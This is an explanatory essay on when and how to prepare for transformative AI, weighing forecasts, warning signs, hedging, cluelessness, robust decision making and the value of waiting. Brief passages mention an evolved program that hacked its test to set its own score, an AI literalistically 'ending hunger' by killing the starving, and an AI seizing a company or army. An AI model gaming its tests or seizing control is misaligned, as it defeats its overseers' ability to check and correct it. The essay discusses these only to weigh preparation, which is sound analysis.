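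Waiting can also seem less harmful afterwards than it was. If the government does nothing until January 2029 and AI has not arrived, officials can rule out the 28% chance that it would arrive by then. The chance that a four-year programme will be ready in time is now 37 out of the remaining 72, or 51%. That is almost as good as the 54.5% they would have had in 2027, so they may conclude that the delay did little harm. But this leaves out the cases in which AI arrived while they were waiting. Counting those, the chance in 2027 that a programme starting in 2029 would be ready in time was 37%.

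### One leap or many steps

The die is a good model only if a single discovery could produce AI, which Hanson told AI Impacts he doubts. If human-level AI needs one great discovery and the average wait is 200 years, there is a 0.5% chance of it every year, and he agrees that someone should do something now. But if it needs hundreds of small advances, the wait will be 200 years, give or take perhaps 10%, and people will be able to see roughly how far they have come.

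If the event depends on a single leap that takes 200 years on average, the chance that it arrives in the next five years is roughly 2.5%. If it depends on 200 independent steps that each take a year on average, the total typically differs from 200 years by about 14, and the chance of arrival within five years is practically zero.

Hanson's evidence is that most innovation consists of many small improvements. Even the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and in any academic field a few famous papers receive only a small share of the citations. He also thinks people who have spent decades on AI can tell that they are not nearly finished. The recent record supports that last claim less, because the experts' sense of how much remained has changed quickly.

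Smooth progress can also have sudden effects. Wiblin points out that Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities had risen steadily since September 2024, yet tens of thousands of programmers suddenly found AI agents worth using in December 2025. He explains that the chance of a mistake at each step of a long task had finally become low enough. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task 37% of the time, but at 99.9% it will complete the task 90% of the time. So even if Hanson is right about how machines improve, people could have little time between the first useful system and a very disruptive one.

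### Will anyone agree on a warning?

Yudkowsky argues that no sign will tell people when to stop waiting, though most people who want to wait expect one. He begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but 10% of the time when they sat with two actors pretending not to care. Yudkowsky thinks the students who sat with the actors were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm removes that fear, even though most alarms are false, because everyone then knows that it is acceptable to leave.

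Yudkowsky expects many signs of progress in AI, but none that everyone will accept as a warning. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could conclude either that AI had advanced or that chess was easier than they had thought, and he expects the same argument after every later milestone. Experts may not see the event coming either. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave hesitant answers.

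In a reply to Yudkowsky, Katja Grace (2021) argues that even real fire alarms don't work the way he describes. In a later rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm also rang, and people who sat with actors still stayed in the room. She thinks people usually respond to dangers as evidence builds up, discussion spreads and a few brave individuals risk embarrassment by speaking early. She admits that this process isn't obviously good enough for AI. But if she is right, people can act at any point as the evidence grows, rather than having to choose between acting now and waiting for an alarm that never rings.

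Hanson is more optimistic that there will be signs. He told AI Impacts that most technologies go wrong often and on a small scale, so people can study real failures, such as car crashes, before deciding how to make the technology safer. He doubts that there are many big AI problems that people must solve together before seeing any concrete trace of them. He suggested that it might be time to set up a tracking system to show when the real work should start. In his own research, which used ratings of how automated about 800 kinds of American job were, he found that the factors that predict which jobs are more automated had hardly changed in 20 years.

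Hanson and Yudkowsky could both be right, since AI systems may fail in many small, visible ways while people still argue about what the failures mean. Officials at Nevado del Ruiz had a map of the expected mudflows and still did not order an evacuation. So besides taking measurements, someone has to decide in advance which result will start which piece of work, and check whether there would be enough time left to finish it.

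Yudkowsky asks people who want to wait to provide this kind of schedule, and says that without one they are just procrastinating. This is his best argument, and it does not depend on his stronger claim that agreement will never come. He says nobody can predict how AI will develop, yet he is oddly certain about how people will react to it. By 2025 the position had softened somewhat. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for his book with Nate Soares, calls it a hard question whether alarming events will come before the disaster, but insists that people are not ready to make full use of them.

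### Hedging and betting

People will be least prepared if AI arrives early. Ord therefore recommends hedging by putting somewhat more effort into early dates than their probability alone would justify. Suppose that AI has a 28% chance of arriving in the present presidential term, as Kokotajlo estimates, and that the same work would do twice as much good in that case because so few other people will have prepared. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the money spent, so that each further dollar does less good than the last, the best share of the budget for early arrival is 0.56 ÷ (0.56 + 0.72), or about 44%. This is more than the 28% that the probability alone would justify, but well below the 90% that a funder betting on early arrival might spend.

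Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge too little. He worries that some people who already work on AI risk may instead have moved from hedging against very early dates to betting on them, because they make many more pleas for work aimed at those dates than for work aimed at late ones. He isn't sure, since it is hard to know everything the field is doing.

If AI comes late, plans made for an early arrival may not fit the world by then. Ord imagines arrival in 2035. Somebody else will be president, and today's leading AI companies may have gone bankrupt. American limits on chip exports will have given China 13 years to build its own chip industry. The White House considered this danger when drafting the limits but discounted it because it was focused on earlier dates. AI may have pushed unemployment above 10%, and voters may accept laws that no politician would propose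 now. Someone who expects AI in 2028 might give up a principle to win over the people currently running a company or a ministry, but those people may no longer have influence by 2035.

Starting work early is different from planning for AI to arrive early. A ten-year research programme could start this year, but it would help only if AI takes more than ten years to arrive. Ord's reason to start now, whatever the date, is that fewer people work on AI safety and governance today than probably will later, so each person's work counts for more. He thinks this advantage sometimes outweighs the chance that the work comes too late.

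Hedging can also turn into a search for the plan that nobody will blame you for. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists choosing the plan that minimises regret, instead of the one that does the most good, as a mistake people make. For example, there is a one in five chance that Ord will regret having written his book, but if he didn't write it, he would lose the benefit in the other four cases.

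### When the named year passes

A forecaster who names a year usually means the median, the date by which they think the event is 50% likely to have happened. Ord says most people take it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, because many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a precise prediction. Kokotajlo and his co-writers meant it to illustrate what an early arrival might look like, and when they were writing it, Kokotajlo's median was no longer 2027.

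Even a warning that gets the probability right will usually look like a false alarm. By Kokotajlo's figures, there is a 72% chance that the current presidential term ends without transformative AI. If the chance of its arrival is 20% in each five-year period, there is a 51% chance that it won't arrive within 15 years. Someone who had correctly given those odds would then look the same to the public as someone who had been wrong for 15 years.

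Hanson compares the problem to space colonisation. He told AI Impacts that enthusiasts have been saying for 50 years that its time has come, and that when it does come, people may be too tired of hearing this to respond. He would worry less if there were only 100 experts on AI risk and not 100,000 fans repeating the message without the caveats. But in computer security, his own example of a field with sober experts, specialists give careful and roughly accurate warnings, and most firms ignore them because they have more urgent business.

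The benefits of a warning can be weighed against the trust it loses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loud public campaign raises the chance of a good response by 20 percentage points if AI arrives in the present term, but lowers it by 5 points if AI arrives later, because people have stopped listening. On Kokotajlo's odds, the campaign gains 5.6 points (0.28 × 20) and loses 3.6 (0.72 × 5), so it is worth running. If the later loss is 8 points, the campaign does slightly more harm than good, and nobody has measured the real loss.

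Some preparations hardly carry this risk. A government can train specialists or test AI systems without telling the public that a catastrophe is close, so it has no failed prediction to explain if 2030 passes without one. When a warning is necessary, its wording matters. In Hanson's example, an engineer who says that a pipe will break soon loses credibility if it holds, but one who says only that it could break and that someone ought to fix it does not.

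## When the nature of the event is unknown

If someone had told Alan Turing in 1945 that computer hacking would be a serious problem in fifty years, knowing the date would hardly have helped him, because nobody had yet seen a computer network. He might have proposed a locked box for the punch cards, which would stop a spy who walked into the room but not an attacker on another continent. Alexander's commenters expected AI safety research from 2015 to look just as silly one day.

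Alexander's answer, that researchers can study problems many designs share, depends on knowing something about future AI. He said he would be extremely surprised if it used neither reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for results) nor formal mathematical decision-making. One shared problem is that a machine might take control of its own reward. Among his examples was a program that bred pieces of code and kept those that scored best on a test, until it produced code that broke into the test and set its own score absurdly high. He was retelling this from memory and couldn't find the source. Another problem is that a machine might follow the wording of an order and ignore its purpose. If people told it to end world hunger, it might kill everyone who was starving.

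He compared early preparation to space travel. Nobody can build a ship that reaches even half the speed of light, but physicists already know that relativity is the obstacle to traveling faster than light, and they have some ideas for overcoming it. If people in 2100 needed a faster-than-light ship by 2120, they would not have to spend half that time on basic physics. He wasn't suggesting that anyone in 2015 should write a conscience for a machine built in 2075.

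Turing's work supports Alexander better than the punch card example suggests. In 1936, before anyone had built an electronic general-purpose computer, Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. It follows that no scanner can correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless, which still limits antivirus software. However, the proof would not have helped a bank protect its customers' passwords. Early research on a broad class of systems can rule out some kinds of solution, but most of the practical work has to wait until the system exists.

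### Cowen and the alien starship

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which means giving a low probability to every specific story about where it leads, including the one in which it kills everyone. He argues that nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea what they would lead to. They made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but they also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and may have contributed to Europe's wars of religion. People at the start of the fossil-fuel era were no better at predicting its effects.

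He also explains why intelligent people might talk themselves into pessimism. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so it is easy to tell a story in which everything ends. Nobody can explain in advance how a transformed world would work. The longer people speculate, the more likely disaster seems to them.

Cowen expects readers to ask whether they would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He replies that they can't stay on the ground. Most living Americans have known only a period without radical technological change, and he thinks that period is ending whatever they do, so they may as well get the benefits of AI.

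In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander accused Cowen of arguing that nobody can predict anything about AI and "therefore, it'll be fine", which Alexander called the safe uncertainty fallacy. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth, nobody would be reassured by having no idea what it was going to do.

Alexander wasn't sure what the strong version of Cowen's argument would be, so he tried three. One was that inventions hardly ever kill everyone, so without strong evidence we should assume that AI won't either. But the answer depends on what you compare AI with. By Alexander's count, none of the roughly one hundred major inventions since farming began has wiped out humanity, which would put the risk at about 0%. He also counts about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor among our ancestors, which would put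 the risk at about 100%.

Alexander also considers treating extinction as one of a hundred possible outcomes, which would give it a 1% chance. By that reasoning, you could halve the danger from the starship by thinking of another hundred things the aliens might want. The last possibility he considers is that a danger counts as zero until somebody proves it. He compares this to doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

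Alexander is less convincing when he says that you should give a claim a 50% chance if you know nothing at all about it. This treats two outcomes as equally likely, just as the argument he rejected treated a hundred outcomes as equally likely. If you ask whether AI will kill everyone, make everyone rich or change very little, the same rule gives each outcome a third. Complete ignorance doesn't support 50% any better than 1%. His own 33% estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction has to rest on his other arguments.

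His criticism also leaves out part of Cowen's essay. Cowen supports research on alignment and has funded some of it. He expects AI to do a good deal of harm, though he thinks the good will considerably outweigh it. This last forecast is hard to reconcile with his agnosticism, because he says nobody can predict the long-term effects of a radical new technology.

Cowen's argument is much stronger when applied to remedies. Someone who worried about the printing press in 1450 could have banned it, licensed the printers or taught more people to read, but could not have known which of these would prevent a religious war and which might start one. Similarly, someone who can't foresee what AI will do can't be confident that a particular law or safeguard will help. This uncertainty makes preparation less likely to avert the harm, but it doesn't make the harm itself less likely.

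It also counts more heavily against some measures than others. EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports Cowen's view that people who fear AI are too willing to reduce freedom and give the state more power because of a risk that is far from certain. This view is compatible with funding alignment research, since a grant that achieves nothing usually wastes only money.

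Preparation can be worthwhile even if every specific story is unlikely. Suppose there are 100 equally likely stories about AI and 30 of them end in catastrophe. Each story has only a 1% chance, as Cowen would expect, but the chance of catastrophe is 30%. A safeguard that works in one of the 30 has a 1% chance of averting a catastrophe, while a trained team that could deal with half of them has a 15% chance. Cowen's argument is a good reason to spend little on the safeguard, but a much weaker reason not to train the team.

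### Steering early or late

Waiting until a technology's effects are clear before trying to control it often fails, as David Collingridge explained in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, he concluded, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

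More research can't entirely remove early ignorance about a new technology's effects. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, the technology is still changing, and its effects become visible only as people put it into products, use it on a large scale and build it into their social and economic life. The same process makes the technology hard to change later.

Acting early can be better than waiting, even when people don't know what will go wrong. Suppose engineers can think of 20 possible safeguards, only one of which will turn out to matter. Each costs $1 million to build in at the start, while adding the right one later, when millions of people depend on the technology, costs $500 million. Installing all 20 now costs $20 million, much less than waiting to find out which one they need. If the later change would cost only $15 million, they should wait. If the right safeguard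 isn't among the 20, as a firewall wouldn't have been in 1945, they lose the $20 million and still have to pay for the late change.

Collingridge thought people could address the dilemma by keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies whose mistakes they can correct later, a quality he called corrigibility. He also preferred systems made of many small units to those that depend on a few very large units with specialised, expensive infrastructure. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often cite the dilemma without engaging much with the rest of his work.

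This advice is useful for AI because it doesn't require anyone to know what will go wrong. A tax office that buys AI from three suppliers, and keeps some staff who can do the work by hand, can stop using a system that goes wrong. If it dismisses those staff, it may have to keep running a system its managers know is faulty. But Collingridge's approach offers little protection if the first serious failure is irreversible, which is what people who fear extinction worry about.

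### Ignorance that cancels out and ignorance that doesn't

Some philosophers worry more generally that nobody can tell which actions will turn out well. Every action has unforeseeable effects, and these may matter more in the long run than the intended ones. Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that this problem is serious for some decisions and harmless for others.

Suppose you stop to help an old woman across the road. You both get home slightly later and slightly delay other people, and some of them conceive a different child that day than they otherwise would have. Everything that child does is then partly a result of your help. These effects don't fade with time, and Greaves shows that they are unlikely to cancel out exactly. If each effect is equally likely to be good or bad, the typical total grows with the square root of the number of effects. With 10,000 effects of equal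 size, the typical total is about 80 times the size of a single effect. So the unforeseen effects will probably outweigh the good you did for the woman.

But you had no reason to expect those effects to be bad rather than good. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which leaving her at the kerb does. They cancel out in the expected value, so you can decide based on what you can foresee.

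This reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when there is no more evidence for one than for another. The principle gives contradictory answers when the possibilities can be divided up in several ways. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf, the chance that it is red is 50% if the options are "red" and "not red", but 10% if they are ten colours. Alexander's 50% rule has the same weakness. Greaves thinks a limited version of the principle is still safe when every possibility has an exact counterpart, as in the case of the old woman.

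Greaves's harder example is a charity that gives out bednets to protect people from malaria. The usual calculation counts the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving children also affects the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Foreign money for health care might also make people less likely to demand it from their own governments. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so you can't assume that they cancel out. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. You have some reasons to think that one choice would have better unforeseen effects, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them.

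Early work on AI is a case of complex cluelessness, because the arguments that it lowers the risk depend on quite different facts from the arguments that it raises the risk. The programme that could move a 1% risk by a hundredth of its size in either direction saves 160,000 expected lives if it has a 60% chance of lowering the risk. If the evidence doesn't let you settle on any one figure between 40% and 70% for that chance, the expected result could be anywhere from 160,000 lives lost to 320,000 lives saved.

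Greaves considers three rules for choosing when the probability is a range. A liberal rule permits any option unless another is better at every probability in the range, so you may run the programme or not. A restrictive rule forbids any option if another is better at even one probability in the range, so it forbids both. Under a third rule, it is indeterminate whether either choice is permissible. She finds the third rule the most promising explanation of why such decisions feel uncomfortable.

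None of these rules favours doing nothing, because leaving AI alone also has unforeseen effects and each rule applies to it just as it does to running the programme. Anyone who refuses to prepare because the effects are too uncertain would need to explain why the same uncertainty doesn't count against doing nothing. Giving the money to a health charity doesn't avoid this uncertainty either, since bednets are Greaves's main example of it.

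Complex cluelessness weakens the claim that people ought to prepare. If a programme definitely has a 60% chance of lowering the risk, someone who cares only about expected lives has to support it. If the chance could be anything from 40% to 70%, the liberal rule allows them to refuse. Greaves notes that many people give less to charity, or nothing, because they aren't confident that their money will do good.

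She also points out that governments deciding whether to go to war or raise taxes are in the same position, as are people deciding whether to have children. Most of them accept some arbitrariness and decide anyway. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If so, it is also a bigger problem for everyday acts like helping an old woman across the road, so it is hardly a special reason to neglect AI.

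A practical response is to look for preparations that face fewer serious objections. A different programme with a 55% to 70% chance of lowering the risk would be better than doing nothing at every probability in that range, and all three rules would support it. It might be easier to keep that chance above 50% for research that outsiders can check before release than for research that immediately makes AI more capable.

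### Choosing for many futures

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, developed a method for comparing options without first agreeing on probabilities, called robust decision making. Planners usually predict the future and then look for the best action. Here they begin with a plan and search for futures in which it fails. The method has five main steps:

1. The people involved list what they could do, what they can't control, how actions might lead to results, and how they would judge those results. People with different values can each use their own measure.
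2. A computer calculates how each option performs under hundreds or even millions of combinations of assumptions.
3. Analysts work out each option's regret in each future, and look for an option whose regret is small in most futures and on most of the measures.
4. They try to break that option by searching for futures in which it does badly. They then redesign it, often by adding a rule for changing course when new information arrives.
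5. When they can't improve it any further, they work out how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be before another option became the better choice.

Regret is how far an option falls short of the best one available in the same future:

*regret of an option = score of the best option in that future − score of this option in that future*

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and pollution in the 21st century. They tested a policy of slightly speeding up the fall in pollution per unit of output. In almost all of the 121 futures they examined, it did fairly well on a measure of conditions in rich countries. But it did badly in many futures when they gave weight to the environment or to poor countries, and no other fixed policy did well throughout. They then tried policies with milestones, and finally added a "safety valve", which *Shaping the Future* (Popper,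 Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes as a mechanism to make sure that emissions fall without the cost rising too far. The policy with the safety valve still failed in a few futures.

A water agency in southern California has used the method on its 25-year plan. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, tested the plan in 200 simulated cases. In 120 of them, it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. The main danger was a combination of at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less water seeping into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected. If the agency kept the same first steps but checked every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and corrected the plan if it was, the number of expensive cases fell to about 30. Additional recycling and storage reduced it to 25. By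 RAND's own account, the analysis helped win over even customers who doubted climate change, because nobody had to agree on how likely a dry future was.

The robust option doesn't always have the highest expected value. The scores in the invented example below measure how much better or worse each option is than no preparation.

| Option | AI takes the expected form (60% chance) | AI takes another form (20%) | Transformative AI never comes (20%) | Expected value | Largest regret |
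|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard for the expected design | 100 | −20 | −20 | 52 | 70 |
| General capacity: trained staff, testing, legal authority | 60 | 50 | −10 | 44 | 40 |
| No preparation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The safeguard has the highest expected value, at 52 (0.6 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 − 0.2 × 20). But if AI takes another form, the safeguard scores −20 while general capacity scores 50, so the safeguard's regret is 70. General capacity is the robust choice because it never scores more than 40 points below the best option.

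The final step is to find which beliefs would change the choice. If the chance that transformative AI never comes stays at 20%, the safeguard has the higher expected value only when the expected form is more than about 53% likely. Someone who puts that likelihood at 70% should build the safeguard. A group split between 30% and 60% could reasonably choose general capacity. Making no preparations is better than general capacity only if the chance that transformative AI never comes is above roughly 85%.

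Adding a bad option can change which option has the smallest maximum regret. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme that scores 180 if AI takes the expected form and −200 in both other futures. It would be the worst choice by regret, and its expected value is only 28. But because it scores so well in the expected future, it raises the largest regret of general capacity from 40 to 120, and the safeguard's to only 80. The safeguard now has the smallest maximum regret, though neither it nor general capacity has changed. Lempert and colleagues discuss other weaknesses of minimising the largest regret, such as giving too much weight to very unlikely disasters. They therefore don't apply the rule mechanically, and look for options that do reasonably well across a wide range of futures.

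A bigger difficulty for AI is that someone has to supply the futures and the scores. The water agency had a computer model that linked rainfall to shortages, but nobody has a comparable model that links a safety programme to the effects of transformative AI. Lempert and colleagues warn that their method is most likely to go wrong when the set of futures isn't diverse enough, so they would rather include some impossible futures than leave out one that matters. Even so, a group planning for computer security in 1945 could have tested its ideas against many kinds of spy without considering computer networks.

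The redesign step can help with this, because a plan that people can change doesn't have to anticipate everything. In the table, general capacity scores 60 if AI takes the expected form. If the trained staff could wait until that form was clear and then build the safeguard, the score might rise to 90. General capacity would then have the highest expected value, at 62, as well as the smallest regret. But the staff would need enough time to finish the safeguard after learning what form AI would take and before it arrived.

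## Reasons to wait

Trained staff who can build the right safeguard once they know what AI looks like may be worth more than a safeguard built on a guess. Robin Hanson goes much further. He thinks nearly all work on AI risk, except monitoring by a small group, should wait until dangerous systems exist.

### Hanson's case

Hanson gave AI Impacts two reasons to wait that apply to almost any distant problem. People will know more later, and whatever they save now will let them do more later. He accepts some exceptions, such as important choices that people can make only early on, but he thinks anyone who wants to start early has to show that AI is one of them.

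People assigned to study nuclear war in the year 1000 might have realized that rival powers sometimes do better by agreeing not to build a weapon, but Hanson doubts that they could have done anything useful with the idea except write it down.

He doesn't object to preparing for events that may never come. The designers of a nuclear plant consider everything that could break, and every pair of things that could break together, and then change the design, even though most of those failures never happen. But they can do this only because they have a plan of the plant. If they had only the idea of getting electricity from atoms, they couldn't say which pipe might burst.

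Hanson therefore separates solving actual problems, which will eventually take most of the effort, from thinking in general about what might go wrong. He thinks 100 people are probably enough for the general thinking, and 10 might be. He wants some people on it at all times, because judging when to do more requires knowing the subject. He worries less about the number of researchers than about the share of serious thinkers about the future who focus mainly on AI. He would divide attention among possible futures roughly in proportion to their probability, with some extra for the most extreme.

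In 2022 Hanson explained on his blog, Overcoming Bias, why he expects later work to be good enough. *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* describes a future in which many competing firms sell AI systems of similar ability. The systems improve gradually, and people deal with most problems as they appear. If an AI that schedules taxis stops sending them to passengers, the taxi company will soon notice and replace it. An AI that runs a whole company or army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But managers and generals already stage coups, and Hanson doesn't see why outsiders should worry more when an army's owners lose it to an AI than when they lose it to a human. Where bystanders could get hurt, as with cars and planes, he would rely on liability insurance.

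He adds that controlling a system has usually depended on knowing in detail how it does its job. Nobody has that knowledge of future AI, so he would rather invest the money now and pay for more analysis later.

Some of this holds only if the danger is small enough. An insurer can pay for a crashed car but can't compensate anyone for human extinction. Competition helps the taxi company only if the replacement AI doesn't have the same fault, but it might if every supplier trains its systems in much the same way.

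Investing money to spend later is also a weaker reason to wait if AI may arrive soon. One dollar invested at 5% a year becomes $4.30 after 30 years, which is a good reason to wait if AI is a century away, as Hanson thought in 2019. But Ord's median date for AI is 2038. A dollar invested in 2026 would have grown to about $1.80 by then, but on his forecast there is an even chance that it would come too late, so on average it would pay for only 90 cents' worth of useful work. The argument also doesn't apply to people's time, because a year that a mathematician spends on something else in 2026 doesn't grow into four years of work by 2056.

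### If progress is sudden, and if it isn't

Hanson accepts that people should start preparing now if a single leap could produce AI that nobody can influence afterwards. On the blog they shared, Yudkowsky argued that computers would improve slowly until one system suddenly became far more capable than all the others and overwhelmed every other power on Earth. Hanson gives this some probability, but thinks it would take breakthroughs much larger than the history of technology would lead him to expect. One kind of engine may improve suddenly, but transport as a whole improves more smoothly because its progress combines many separate improvements. Mental work is an even broader category, so he expects it to improve more smoothly still.

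He is more puzzled by people who reject Yudkowsky's scenario but still think early work is urgent. He asks why it would be especially valuable to design controls for AI now if it improves about as gradually as other technologies.

*Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, a reply from 2019, argues that sudden advances are compatible with Hanson's evidence that most innovation consists of small steps. Mathematicians failed to prove the Poincaré conjecture for about 100 years, until Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. He built on ideas from the 1980s, so the progress can look gradual in hindsight. But before he finished, nobody knew how many steps were left, or even whether those ideas would lead to a proof. Similarly, one version of an AI might get little out of the world's books, software and computers, while the next could use all of them.

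The reply argues that if making AI safe takes five years longer than developing it, people are in trouble even if progress is gradual. It describes a scenario in which AI systems become more powerful and cause worse accidents every year for a decade or two. Engineers can reproduce the faults, but each remedy either fails or makes the system less useful. Some countries regulate the research, while people elsewhere convince themselves that a more capable system would understand humans better and behave. Engineers might therefore see the same failure many times without finding a remedy, whereas Hanson expects small failures to show them what to fix.

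This is the best answer to his question. It shows that plenty of warning may not be enough, but not that early research would find the remedy.

The reply also describes the kind of early choice Hanson asked for. Today's research affects which type of AI people eventually build, and some types may be much harder to control. Researchers can abandon a dangerous approach fairly easily while it is decades from producing anything, but once someone has published working code, it would be very hard to get the whole world to agree not to run it. As with Collingridge's dilemma, however, somebody has to recognise the dangerous approach while it is still an idea, and Hanson's main point is that people usually can't.

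Hanson's case for waiting has weakened by his own standard. He told AI Impacts that it was already right to work on problems people could see, such as computer security and faked videos. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks, and researchers can examine how a particular agent fails, much as engineers do with a nuclear plant. Anyone who expects transformative AI to grow out of these systems has at least a rough version of the design Hanson wanted to wait for. His advice to wait still makes sense for someone who expects transformative AI to work quite differently.

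### Money and harm that nobody can recover

Economists measure the value of waiting more precisely. Suppose a government could flood a valley to build a dam worth 100. The valley in its natural state is worth either 40 or 140, with equal probability, and a survey will soon show which. The expected loss from flooding is 90, so building now has an expected gain of 10, and a simple cost-benefit comparison favours the dam.

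If the government waits for the survey, it can choose to build only if the valley turns out to be worth 40. It then gains 60 half the time, an expected gain of 30. That is 20 more than it expects from building now, so it should wait unless the electricity lost to the delay is worth more than 20. Waiting has this advantage even if nobody dislikes risk, because the government can still build a dam later but can't restore a valley it has flooded.

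Arrow and Fisher developed this idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry also developed it that year. Economists call the extra 20 quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible decision. It requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn more before taking it, so waiting would gain nothing if the survey were never coming.

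Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book applied similar reasoning to investment. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) examines how their option value relates to the earlier one. A company that builds a factory can't get all its money back if demand collapses, so it may do better to wait even when the factory looks profitable. The OECD gives the example of a fishing fleet, whose boats have little other use. Money spent on a safeguard for one particular AI design is similarly hard to recover.

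But the harm from AI could also be irreversible, and that favours acting. A government can drop its controls on a pollutant that turns out to be harmless, but it can't undo the collapse of an ecosystem, however much it learns. Similarly, building an unnecessary AI safeguard might waste $10 million, but a society that lacks a safeguard it needs might lose everything. Whether waiting is better overall depends on the size of each loss, and on whether people will learn enough before the harm occurs.

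The prospect of better science can be a reason to be less cautious now, because people who understand a danger better later will also manage it better. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) modelled the use of a good that may cause future damage while scientists gradually learn how serious the damage is. They found that this progress justifies earlier prevention only under some conditions.

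Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, ask when the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should guard against serious harm without waiting for scientific certainty, makes economic sense. They identify conditions in which it is efficient, but also argue that a competitive economy is unlikely to produce precautionary policies by itself. AI companies could face this problem, because a company that holds back a product to study its dangers bears the whole cost of the delay, while its rivals share the benefit and may take its customers.

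### Early work, late work or both

An example with invented numbers shows when waiting is better. A catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, and each round of preparation costs 1. There is a 2% chance that the catastrophe comes before anyone has learned anything useful about it, and an 8% chance that it comes after. Early preparation is partly uninformed and removes 20% of the loss. Later preparation is better informed and removes 50%, and people pay for it only if they can see the catastrophe coming.

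| Plan | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0.10 × 1,000 | 100 |
| Early work only | 1 + 0.10 × 800 | 81 |
| Wait, then do informed work | 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.08 × (1 + 500) | 60.1 |
| Wait, but the warning is short and late work removes only 10% | 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.08 × (1 + 900) | 92.1 |
| Do both, with early work raising what late work removes to 52% | 1 + 0.02 × 800 + 0.08 × (1 + 480) | 55.5 |

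When people must choose between early and late work, they should wait if late work would remove more than about 24% of the loss. With a short warning, late work removes only 10%, so early work is much better. Waiting is also worse if more than about six of the ten percentage points of probability come before anyone has learned anything.

Hanson's point about interest hardly matters here. Late work costs 1 and people pay for it only 8% of the time, so making it free would lower the expected cost of waiting by less than 0.1. Waiting is better because informed work removes 50% of the loss instead of 20%. Saving money matters more when preparation is expensive compared with the loss, or when the budget is too small to pay for both rounds.

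Doing both is the cheapest plan. The early work costs 1 and saves an expected 4, because it removes 20% of the loss in the 2% of cases where the event comes first. Doing both would therefore be cheaper than waiting, with a total of 57.1, even if early work added nothing to what people achieved later. The extra two percentage points it adds to that later achievement save another 1.6.

Early work can also make later work less effective. If later work then removes less than about 46%, instead of 50%, doing both is worse than waiting. This could happen if people spend money they will need later, commit to a safeguard that blocks a better one, or believe they have already solved the problem. But early researchers may also train their successors and rule out ideas that don't work. The argument for waiting is stronger the more early work displaces later work instead of adding to it.

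Hanson's strongest examples assume a choice between preparing now and preparing later. People who studied nuclear war in the year 1000 would have wasted their time, but they wouldn't have prevented anyone from studying it in 1950. Starting research too early mostly wastes the researchers' salaries, but a premature law on how everyone must build a technology can do much more harm.

### Rules based on wrong assumptions

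A law reflects the assumptions made when it was written for as long as it stays in force. Suppose a government had limited how much computing power companies could use to train an AI system, because it expected danger to come from training. Much of the later improvement in reasoning models came from using more computing power after training, when the models answer questions, so a company could have obeyed the law and still built the kind of system it was meant to prevent. The government could amend the law, but this would be harder once officials had learned to enforce it and companies had organised their work around it.

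Stewart argues in *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty* that not knowing how dangerous something is doesn't by itself justify a ban. He rejects strong versions of the precautionary principle, which require regulators to prohibit or control any activity with an uncertain risk of significant harm. But he wants regulators to consider people's aversion to large losses and the value of learning more before a risky activity goes ahead. A regulator who followed him could still delay the release of an AI system if there was something specific to find out.

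*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists many ways a pause in AI development could backfire. People may decide that an early pause was pointless and refuse to support a later one that would have helped. Badly designed rules may make companies spend their time on paperwork instead of reducing the risk. Research may move to less careful countries, or to the military if the rules exempt national security. Chips and algorithms may also keep improving during the pause, so that AI makes a dangerous leap when the pause ends.

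A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait another minute. The people in charge might agree that AI should arrive one day and still find a reason every year to put it off.

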